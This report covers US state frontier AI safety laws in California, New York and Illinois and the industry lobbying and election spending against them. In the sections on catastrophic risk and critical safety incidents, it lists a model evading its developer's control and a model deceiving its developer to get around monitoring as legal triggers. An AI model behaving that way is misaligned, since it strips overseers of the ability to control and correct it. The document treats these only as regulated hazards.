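# Industry opposition to state frontier AI safety laws in the United States, and how legal experts assess it

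## State frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

State frontier AI safety laws in the United States require developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Three states had enacted such laws by early December 2026. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which it rewrote in March 2026. Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in July 2026. Technology companies, investors and trade groups have fought these kinds of laws, though some leading AI laboratories have backed them, and much of the dispute depends on exactly what the statutes require.

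Frontier AI laws are a small part of state AI law. In testimony for the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer said more than 1,000 AI bills were pending nationwide, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. Most such bills cover other subjects, such as digital replicas of dead performers, chatbots, or AI in health care. Colorado's AI Act addresses discrimination by automated decision systems. An argument against "state AI laws" may therefore be fair when applied to Colorado's act but irrelevant to California's SB 53.

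### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the current RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define a frontier model in nearly identical words. All three start from the foundation model, an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can perform a wide range of tasks, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer adds after the original training run.

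A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has the heavier duties. Firms that only use, host or build on another company's model fall outside the definition, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. A hospital that runs its appointment system on Claude, for example, has no duties under these laws. People disagree about where to set the thresholds.

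The harm at issue is also narrow. A risk counts as catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and if a single incident, to which a frontier model materially contributes, would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. And the incident has to involve one of these:

- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
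- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, by a model acting without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Lawful federal government activity does not count, nor does information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

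### Why states legislated before Congress

Congress has passed no comparable statute. The nearest federal precursor was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order imposed reporting requirements for models above 10^26, and the figure in the state laws comes from it, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out. A House task force of 24 members, evenly split between the parties, reported in December 2024. According to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026), the task force preferred a sectoral approach, with rules for specific uses such as medical treatment, over one framework for every industry. A law that regulates a model before anyone has put it to a particular use fits poorly with that preference.

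California's legislature had already passed a broader bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. It would have placed a duty of care on developers to prevent critical harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* cites criticism that the bill's mandates were heavy-handed.

Newsom then appointed a working group of academic experts. Its final report, in June 2025, did not endorse a particular bill but offered what the trade news outlet PYMNTS called a blueprint for a regulatory framework. Wiener reworked a pending bill, SB 53, around transparency and whistleblowers. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that SB 53 omits the "kill switch" for certain AI systems and the third-party audits included in earlier proposals.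 Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. He presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described that version as barring the release of models that pose certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a chapter amendment, a New York device by which the governor signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will promptly change it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the entire original article with one that follows California's law and does not ban releases.

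Almost no opposition to the Illinois bill remained by the time of the vote. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (MeriTalk, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" and blamed special interests for the failure to pass it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Legislators in Michigan (where the sponsor is a Republican) and Massachusetts have introduced similar bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts these bills as further signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

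### What the three laws require

The entries below follow the wording of the statutes because published summaries contradict one another. For example, JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says the RAISE Act requires audits and takes effect in July 2027, but the amended act has no audit requirement and takes effect in January 2027. The confusion may come from earlier drafts, some of which included audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. SB 53 does not specify an effective date. Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they provide otherwise, so DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives 1 January 2026.

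| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
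| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Same | Same, with summaries in machine-readable form |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
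| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and Attorney General |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third-party audit | No | No | Yearly, for large frontier developers |
| Ownership disclosure and administrative fee | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
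| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; the new office for disclosure filings | Attorney General; the emergency agency for disclosure filings |

The central duty is to write and follow a safety framework, which the statutes call a frontier AI framework. A large frontier developer must publish the framework on its website and review it every year. It must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft. The statutes leave the substance of the framework to the companies. Each company sets its own risk thresholds, and no statute fixes the level of danger at which a developer must stop. A company that departs from its published framework breaks the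 law, and if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

The framework requirement is close to what the leading laboratories already did. Both the California Legislature and the New York State Senate included a finding in their bills that the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them disclosed enough or did so consistently. The laws therefore make an existing practice mandatory, which affects any estimate of their cost.

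Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that laboratories commonly publish alongside a model, satisfies the duty if it contains the required information. Developers may redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except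 those made reasonably and in good faith.

Illinois requires transparency reports starting in 2027 but does not require the safety framework, on which the risk summaries in those reports depend, until 2028. During the first year, companies will presumably base their summaries on the frameworks they already keep for California.

Each state also requires large frontier developers to send officials a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, because a model can be dangerous before it is released and a report triggered by release would come too late. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can choose the alternative schedule and notify the state, but in New York the office has to agree to it.

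The three states set different deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. A critical safety incident is one of four events: someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results; a catastrophic risk materializes; a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results; or a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, and that period can start before discovery, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the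 police, within 24 hours. Individual incident reports are exempt from public records laws, but state agencies must produce anonymized public summaries each year. California's Office of Emergency Services must start in January 2027, New York's office in 2028, and the Illinois agency by January 2029.

California and Illinois protect whistleblowers at frontier developers. In both states, "covered employees" are those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent them from telling the authorities or a responsible superior that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. Large frontier developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. California also shifts the burden of proof in court. Once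 an employee proves that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Illinois instead wrote the new act into its general Whistleblower Act, which protects any employee who reports a violation in good faith. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on general labor law.

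Only Illinois requires a third-party audit. Starting in 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency, which includes the duty to follow its own framework. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. There is disagreement over whether enough qualified auditors exist and what an audit of compliance proves about safety.

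Unlike California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file a statement identifying their owners and contact persons, and to split the cost of administering the law among themselves. New York's office may also write rules, including additional reporting requirements, without another vote of the legislature.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three laws share a core template and lists three distinctive features in Illinois: the audit, stronger internal whistleblower procedures, and a bar on local AI regulation. Only the audit is really new compared with California's SB 53, which has the same internal whistleblower channel with the same monthly updates. SB 53 also overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, though more narrowly than Illinois does. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence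 Safety Measures Act* (2026) likewise finds the three laws very similar, with the audit as the prominent exception. That seems right for the list of duties, but a compliance department would notice differences in the deadlines, the recipients of reports, and New York's rulemaking power.

### How state and federal law relate

States can pass laws to protect their residents' safety without permission from Congress, but federal law and the Constitution limit what they can do. Because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, Congress can preempt state law, either by regulating the same subject in a way that conflicts with it or by expressly forbidding states to act. Even when Congress has not acted, the First Amendment restricts state laws that compel speech, and the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule courts have derived from Congress's power over interstate commerce, restricts state laws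 that discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively. The Trump administration is seeking preemption through an executive order President Trump issued in December 2025 and a policy framework the White House published in March 2026 for a federal standard to replace state AI rules. But an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself repeal a state statute. Two attempts to preempt state AI laws through Congress had failed by the time *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) described the framework, and ABC News reported in June that states had meanwhile continued to legislate (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

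The statutes include provisions for a federal law. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York let their agencies designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent, after which a developer can meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following the federal rule. Illinois allows developers to comply with its whole act this way, but the condition is harder to meet because the federal rule would also have to require independent audits.

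### Who the legal experts are

The people who publicly assess these laws have different interests and outlooks. Academics, like the members of California's working group, usually have the least direct stake, though some advise companies or governments. Policy institutes publish research, and many also have a settled outlook on regulation. Thierer, who testified against letting California and New York set national AI policy, works at the R Street Institute, which favors free markets. The American Enterprise Institute, which also favors free markets, published John Bailey's comparison of the three statutes, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Government lawyers act as advocates, since a state attorney general who enforces a law will normally defend it in court, and the US Justice Department argues the administration's position.

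Law firms produce most of the detailed commentary. They write for clients who must comply, or fear they must, and who may pay for help, so their alerts are more useful on what a statute requires than on whether it is wise. Writing for these clients may also lead firms to make the laws sound slightly more complex. Two firms discussed the same Illinois statute in the same month. Davis Wright Tremaine found a common template, while Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) described an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws.

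Industry lawyers and policy staff also publish legal analysis under their own names. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) is probably the most detailed constitutional case against state laws of this type. Perault and Ramaswamy work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI companies. They argue that proposals in California and New York risk imposing costs on the rest of the country that far outweigh the local benefits. Their employer's financial interest does not refute this argument, and the article's date matters more in assessing it. The article appeared on 2 September 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53 and more than six months before New York replaced the text of the RAISE Act.

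## Who opposes these laws, by what means, and with what effect

Industry pushback against frontier AI laws includes any effort by a company, investor or trade group to stop a bill, change its text, or make politicians wary of writing another. Some opponents reject any state rule, while others dislike one provision, will support a bill once legislators amend it, or back a state law until Congress passes a federal one.

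A coalition of business groups rejected state rules altogether in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a notice to legislators before the vote on SB 1047. The coalition wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill and called for a national approach. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected more narrowly in Illinois in May 2026. Dougherty reported that TechNet's representative told a committee the state would be asking private auditors for highly subjective judgments without national standards or certifications. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, took a "support if amended" position on SB 1047 in July 2024, listing the changes it wanted and promising its support if legislators made all of them (Anthropic, 2024). A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying that federal rules would be better but that AI would keep advancing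 before the federal government acted.

Because Congress has passed no frontier AI safety law, it is hard to tell whether opponents of all state rules would also oppose federal ones. OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 suggested no change except leaving the matter to the federal government. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a commentary on the 2024 fight, proposed asking whether OpenAI would support the same bill as a federal law. If it would not, its objection was to the bill's content.

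### Positions bill by bill

| Bill | Opposed | Wanted changes | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress | Google (opposed unless amended), Meta ("concerns"), Anthropic in July | Anthropic in August, with reservations |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | CCIA | OpenAI (credit for following a European code) | Anthropic |
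| RAISE Act, first text (New York, 2025) | Andreessen Horowitz, CCIA, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, Tech:NYC | Some leading AI companies, on early drafts | Labor groups, some startups and investors |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | CCIA, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice | TechNet (audits) | OpenAI, Anthropic |

CCIA is the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Like NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, it is a technology trade group.

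SB 1047 drew the widest opposition. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz among those who lobbied against it. Official positions varied, though: Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that an Assembly analysis listed Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed. Opponents were blunter in letters quoted by Local News Matters. Google warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and the startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders said vague language could "kill California tech".

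Andreessen Horowitz made the most detailed case against the bill in a letter to Wiener on 2 August 2024 (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). The firm objected that the bill would reach startups that modify other companies' models, expose executives to perjury charges over uncertain risk estimates, create new civil liability, and let the attorney general seek the shutdown of a model. It also argued that the bill would add little because criminal law already forbids building weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks. Several of the provisions it objected to, including the perjury clause and the shutdown power, are not in any of the three enacted laws.

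Anthropic became more supportive of SB 1047 as Wiener amended it. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain of this.

SB 53 met less resistance, at least in public. The state Senate passed an earlier version 37 to 0, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). CCIA joined a coalition letter against the bill, which it describes in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). It is less clear whether OpenAI opposed the bill. The New Republic reports that OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had worked on the bill, for "all documents concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". OpenAI also asked Newsom to treat it as compliant with California's requirements because it had signed a voluntary European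 Union code. That request suggests OpenAI accepts some regulation but would prefer to follow a single set of rules.

In New York, CCIA asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that NetChoice and Chamber of Progress did too, and the National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) reports the same of Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Google and Meta. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, told Transformer that he had given the top AI companies two drafts before introducing it. He said some of those he consulted offered "very substantive engagement", while others, notably California venture capital groups, sent no real edits and later spent money to kill the bill. Bores is not a neutral witness, but his account fits the pattern of 2024, when Anthropic sent a list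 of amendments and the California Chamber of Commerce said no amendment would help.

### Lobbying, advertising and warnings of departure

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047. Other companies let their trade associations argue publicly on their behalf. The Nation (2024) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belonged to TechNet when it opposed the bill. Transformer found that every major AI company either lobbied against SB 1047 directly or belonged to a group that did.

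Membership in a trade group is weak evidence of a company's own view, and Transformer cautions against reading too much into it. In the summer of 2024, for example, Anthropic was negotiating amendments to a bill that its trade group wanted to defeat. Still, the arrangement suits a company that wants a bill to fail but prefers not to oppose it publicly. It also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how many companies oppose a given law.

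Opponents spent modest sums on ordinary lobbying in New York. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting local supporters and organizing petitions. The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Almost $60,000 of that went to Google ads about the RAISE Act, which Google showed more than 6 million times. Some Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to Governor Hochul, so the network may have prompted some of the mail her office received.

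Opponents often argue that the laws will drive companies away. Chamber of Progress warned in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that companies would flee California and take their tax revenue with them. The same group called the RAISE Act an "eviction notice" for New York's AI startups, according to the National Law Review. Andreessen Horowitz noted that Apple, HP and Tesla had moved their headquarters or built large sites in other states, and that Apple and Meta had withheld AI features in the European Union.

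The European example is better because the companies there were reacting to regulation of their products. The American moves date from 2020 and 2021, before any state had a frontier AI law, and HP's stated reasons were costs and recruitment. SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can say whether it would have driven companies out. A developer that wanted to escape the enacted laws would have to give up many customers. Dougherty reports that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market.

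### Leading the Future and the campaign against Alex Bores

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. It is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The group and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are among the other biggest donors (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The group says it accepts AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead.

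The network's most prominent target was Bores, who ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the US House. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that the network had spent $7.6 million against him by mid-June. The final figure was more than $8.1 million. Groups that favor AI regulation spent $19 million to help him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). About $15 million of that came from Public First, a network with significant backing from Anthropic, according to Stan.

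Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who led him 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

The circumstances do not strongly support the conclusion that $8 million removed Bores, who wrote a safety law, from politics. Observers already expected Lasher to win. He also had $10 million behind him from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to Gothamist's *Micah Lasher wins primary for high profile Manhattan congressional seat*. Calvin, the Encode lawyer, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him and that the backlash lifted him. Calvin was on Bores's side of the argument, and there is no way to know how the race would have gone without the money. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers,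 as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted, so if the aim was to keep a supporter of the act out of that seat, the campaign failed.

The spending may have had a different aim. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such groups spend partly to send "a signal to other politicians" that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input should expect to become a target. Bores had warned of the same thing during the campaign. There is little sign so far that this has worked. Pritzker signed the Illinois law two weeks after the primary. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He openly attacked AI super PACs and then won his race for the state Senate on the night Bores lost. However, deterrence would be hard to detect, because it would mostly lead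 legislators not to introduce bills, which leaves no record.

### The November 2026 elections

Leading the Future began the year well. It won all three of the Republican House primaries it entered on the first night in March, each with at least $500,000, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The general election went badly. Its biggest bet in a competitive race was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in the South Carolina Senate race, and she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. (Federal filings show $3.2 million for Graham; the higher figure comes from press reports.)

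According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the network lost all three of its competitive general-election races, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) counts only the South Carolina race as competitive. By either count, the network's wins came almost entirely in safe seats, where its money can have made little difference.

Overall win rates are a poor guide to these groups' influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows why, using the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which advertised a success rate of about 92%. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but 10 of the 18 competitive races.

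Supporters of regulation also have trouble showing that their money won races. The Democrats Public First backed won, including Wiener, who took a House seat in California, but most of its Republicans lost. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. Republicans lost with backing from either side of the AI dispute, so party explains more of these results than AI policy does. Hashim thinks the elections made strong federal legislation much more likely, but that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

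By Gage's count, super PACs that favored stronger rules or attacked the industry's political allies spent $44.4 million in 2026, while those on Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million. These totals undermine the common picture of an industry with unlimited money facing advocates with none. Much of the $44.4 million also came from the AI industry. Anthropic alone gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, though not all of that appears as campaign spending.

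The industry's political spending extends beyond federal races. Meta funds its own super PACs to shape AI policy in Texas and California, and Google and Meta both back another, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) listed eight states where AI money had concentrated by August, including California and Illinois. Researchers who collected more than 175 of the ads found that most did not mention AI as an issue, so a voter who saw one would probably not have known that AI regulation was the reason for it.

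### What the opposition changed

Anthropic's two letters show how Wiener changed SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, and CCIA and Transformer described the first version of New York's bill before Hochul renegotiated it. The table compares these early versions with the later ones. For California, comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 is more informative than comparing versions of SB 1047.

| Bill | Provision | Earlier text | Later text |
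|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July to August 2024 | State agency | New Frontier Model Division | No division; some powers moved to an existing agency |
| SB 1047, July to August 2024 | Lawsuits before any harm | Large penalties for an inadequate safety plan | Much narrower, though the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| SB 1047, July to August 2024 | Standard for preventing harm | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
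| SB 1047 to SB 53 | Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
| SB 1047 to SB 53 | Duty of care, audits, shutdown capability | Required | Dropped |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 to March 2026 | Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 to March 2026 | Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
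| RAISE Act, June 2025 to March 2026 | Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 to March 2026 | Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| SB 315, 2026 | Yearly third-party audit | Required | Kept, starting in 2028 |

Most of the changes favored developers, but that alone does not show that developers caused them. A governor or an expert panel might have wanted the same changes.

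The evidence of industry influence is strongest for the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047. Anthropic asked for specific changes on 23 July, and four weeks later it told Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Legislators had removed the Frontier Model Division and narrowed enforcement before harm occurs, as Anthropic had requested. They kept the customer checks for cloud providers, the short reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower rules, all of which the company had wanted to remove or soften. Fortune reported that Wiener had adopted several of Anthropic's amendments.

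The bill failed despite the concessions. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the bill had been "amended substantially" in the Assembly but still found problems with its underlying construct. Eight members of California's congressional delegation, all Democrats and several from districts near Silicon Valley, had asked Newsom for a veto. They complained that the bill focused on extreme and hypothetical risks and neglected present ones such as misinformation and discrimination. The New Republic suspects that campaign money influenced their letter but could not establish how much there was. The members' stated reason differs from the industry's, since a company that fears costs has no particular wish for more rules on discrimination.

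The text of SB 53 closely matches Anthropic's 2024 letter. Anthropic proposed that companies have 15 days to report incidents, publish a redacted safety plan, and keep a copy for five years, and SB 53 includes all three terms. Anthropic also wanted companies to decide what goes into the plan and the state to enforce publication and honesty, and SB 53 comes close to that.

But Newsom's working group is a serious rival explanation. Anthropic credited the group with the "trust but verify" principle that SB 53 carries out through disclosure. Newsom also had his own objections to SB 1047, which CCIA summarizes as a concern that the bill was too broad and not sufficiently based on risk. The working group did have a tie to industry. The New Republic points out that one member, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, runs a startup that Andreessen Horowitz backs, though this does not show that the firm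 influenced the group's report.

SB 53 also has an omission that Anthropic's lobbying cannot explain. Anthropic's 2024 letter called shared liability after a catastrophe "the core of the proposal", meaning that a company should be more likely to pay if a defect in its safety plan contributed to the disaster. SB 53 has no such provision, so in this respect it is weaker than what a leading developer had proposed a year earlier. Andreessen Horowitz had objected to new civil liability, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the tech industry. That may well be right, but Newsom had just vetoed a bill that included a duty of care, which gave Wiener an obvious reason to leave the duty out of the next one regardless of lobbying.

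The effect of lobbying is less clear in New York. Opponents lobbied heavily between June and December 2025, and the final text dropped the release ban they disliked. During those same months Newsom signed SB 53, which gave Hochul a template from the largest state. Copying California would have produced most of the changes without any lobbying. It would also explain why the casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50, a change that brings more events under the law and that no developer had reason to request. New York also kept its 72-hour deadline, although CCIA had contrasted it with California's 15 days, and created an office with the power to write further rules, which suggests that the industry did not dictate the terms. Most likely, lobbying gave Hochul a reason to renegotiate and California gave her the text, but the public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

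The audit requirement in earlier drafts of New York's bill was apparently removed before the legislature voted, not during the later negotiations with the governor. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that New York "initially passed" an audit requirement, which then disappeared during negotiations with heavy industry influence. But in October 2025, before those negotiations had finished, CCIA wrote that neither state's bill required third-party audits and complained that some people were lobbying to add them. CCIA opposed audits and was unlikely to overlook a mandate in the bill. Industry may still have been responsible for the earlier removal.

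Illinois legislators kept an audit mandate in their bill even though NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress all argued that it was premature because no certified auditors or settled methods existed. The change since 2024 was that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the bill. Trade groups have difficulty convincing legislators that a duty is unworkable when two of the few companies that would bear it support it. The endorsements may not have been decisive, since this is only one case and Pritzker plainly wanted to sign a bill.

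### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Critics on both sides of this dispute allege it, but they mean nearly opposite things by the term.

Supporters of stronger laws say that companies weakened the statutes through lobbying until they required only what the companies were already doing. The claim has considerable merit, since the leading laboratories already had safety frameworks, and even the Illinois audit checks a company only against its own promises. Scott Wisor, whose group Secure AI helped shape SB 315, told Dougherty that a developer could follow its framework fully and still release something risky. The NYU center adds that some frameworks are too vague to audit, with phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

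A law that only codifies existing practice still prevents companies from abandoning it when a competitor gets ahead. Anthropic told Newsom in 2024 that some developers had still not adopted safety plans, that others were vague about theirs, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. Bores said he wrote the RAISE Act because companies had released models without the safety documents they promised the White House in 2023. Anthropic also argued for leaving the content of the plans open, because its own policy was less than a year old, its first use had exposed many ambiguities, and a state that fixed the details early might fix the wrong ones. This argument does not depend on self-interest, but it was stronger in 2024 than it is now, after two more years of practice.

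Opponents of the laws use the word "capture" differently, arguing that large laboratories welcome regulation because it burdens smaller rivals. Freedom with AI, a group quoted by Chamber of Progress, called SB 1047 a "play for regulatory capture by the big corps with closed models". Andreessen Horowitz argued that large companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups must hire expensive outside counsel.

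The behavior of the large companies in 2024 is hard to reconcile with the argument that SB 1047 would favor them over startups. Transformer found that no big technology company publicly supported the bill and that many opposed it. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* challenged those who had predicted a permanent monjpoly for OpenAI to explain why the company was fighting the bill. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which made the argument, were not speaking only for small companies, since both owned stakes in OpenAI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the bill would not impose exorbitant costs on startups. Andreessen Horowitz answered that even early-stage startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but the evidence it cited showed only that startups had raised such sums from investors, not that they had spent them on training.

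The charge that these laws are meant to crush small companies fits the enacted ones even less well. Their main duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, so they cannot serve that purpose. CCIA makes the opposite complaint, though both could be sincere. It objects that SB 53 and the RAISE Act focus on large developers and ignore small ones that can build equally risky models.

A narrower version of the argument holds up. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that, as a company that "invests heavily in safety", it thought it important to spread that attitude across the industry. It already pays for testing and documentation, and a law that makes its large competitors pay too gives it a real commercial advantage over other developers of its size. Any law that sets a minimum standard similarly benefits companies that already meet it, as hygiene inspections benefit a food company with clean kitchens.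 Whether the standard is worth having depends on what it prevents and what it costs, not on its supporters' motives.

### The laboratories' positions since mid-2026

OpenAI has changed its position the most. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047 and wanted the federal government to act instead. In April 2026 Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was still well placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel" through aligned laws. By July Pritzker had signed SB 315 with the support of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

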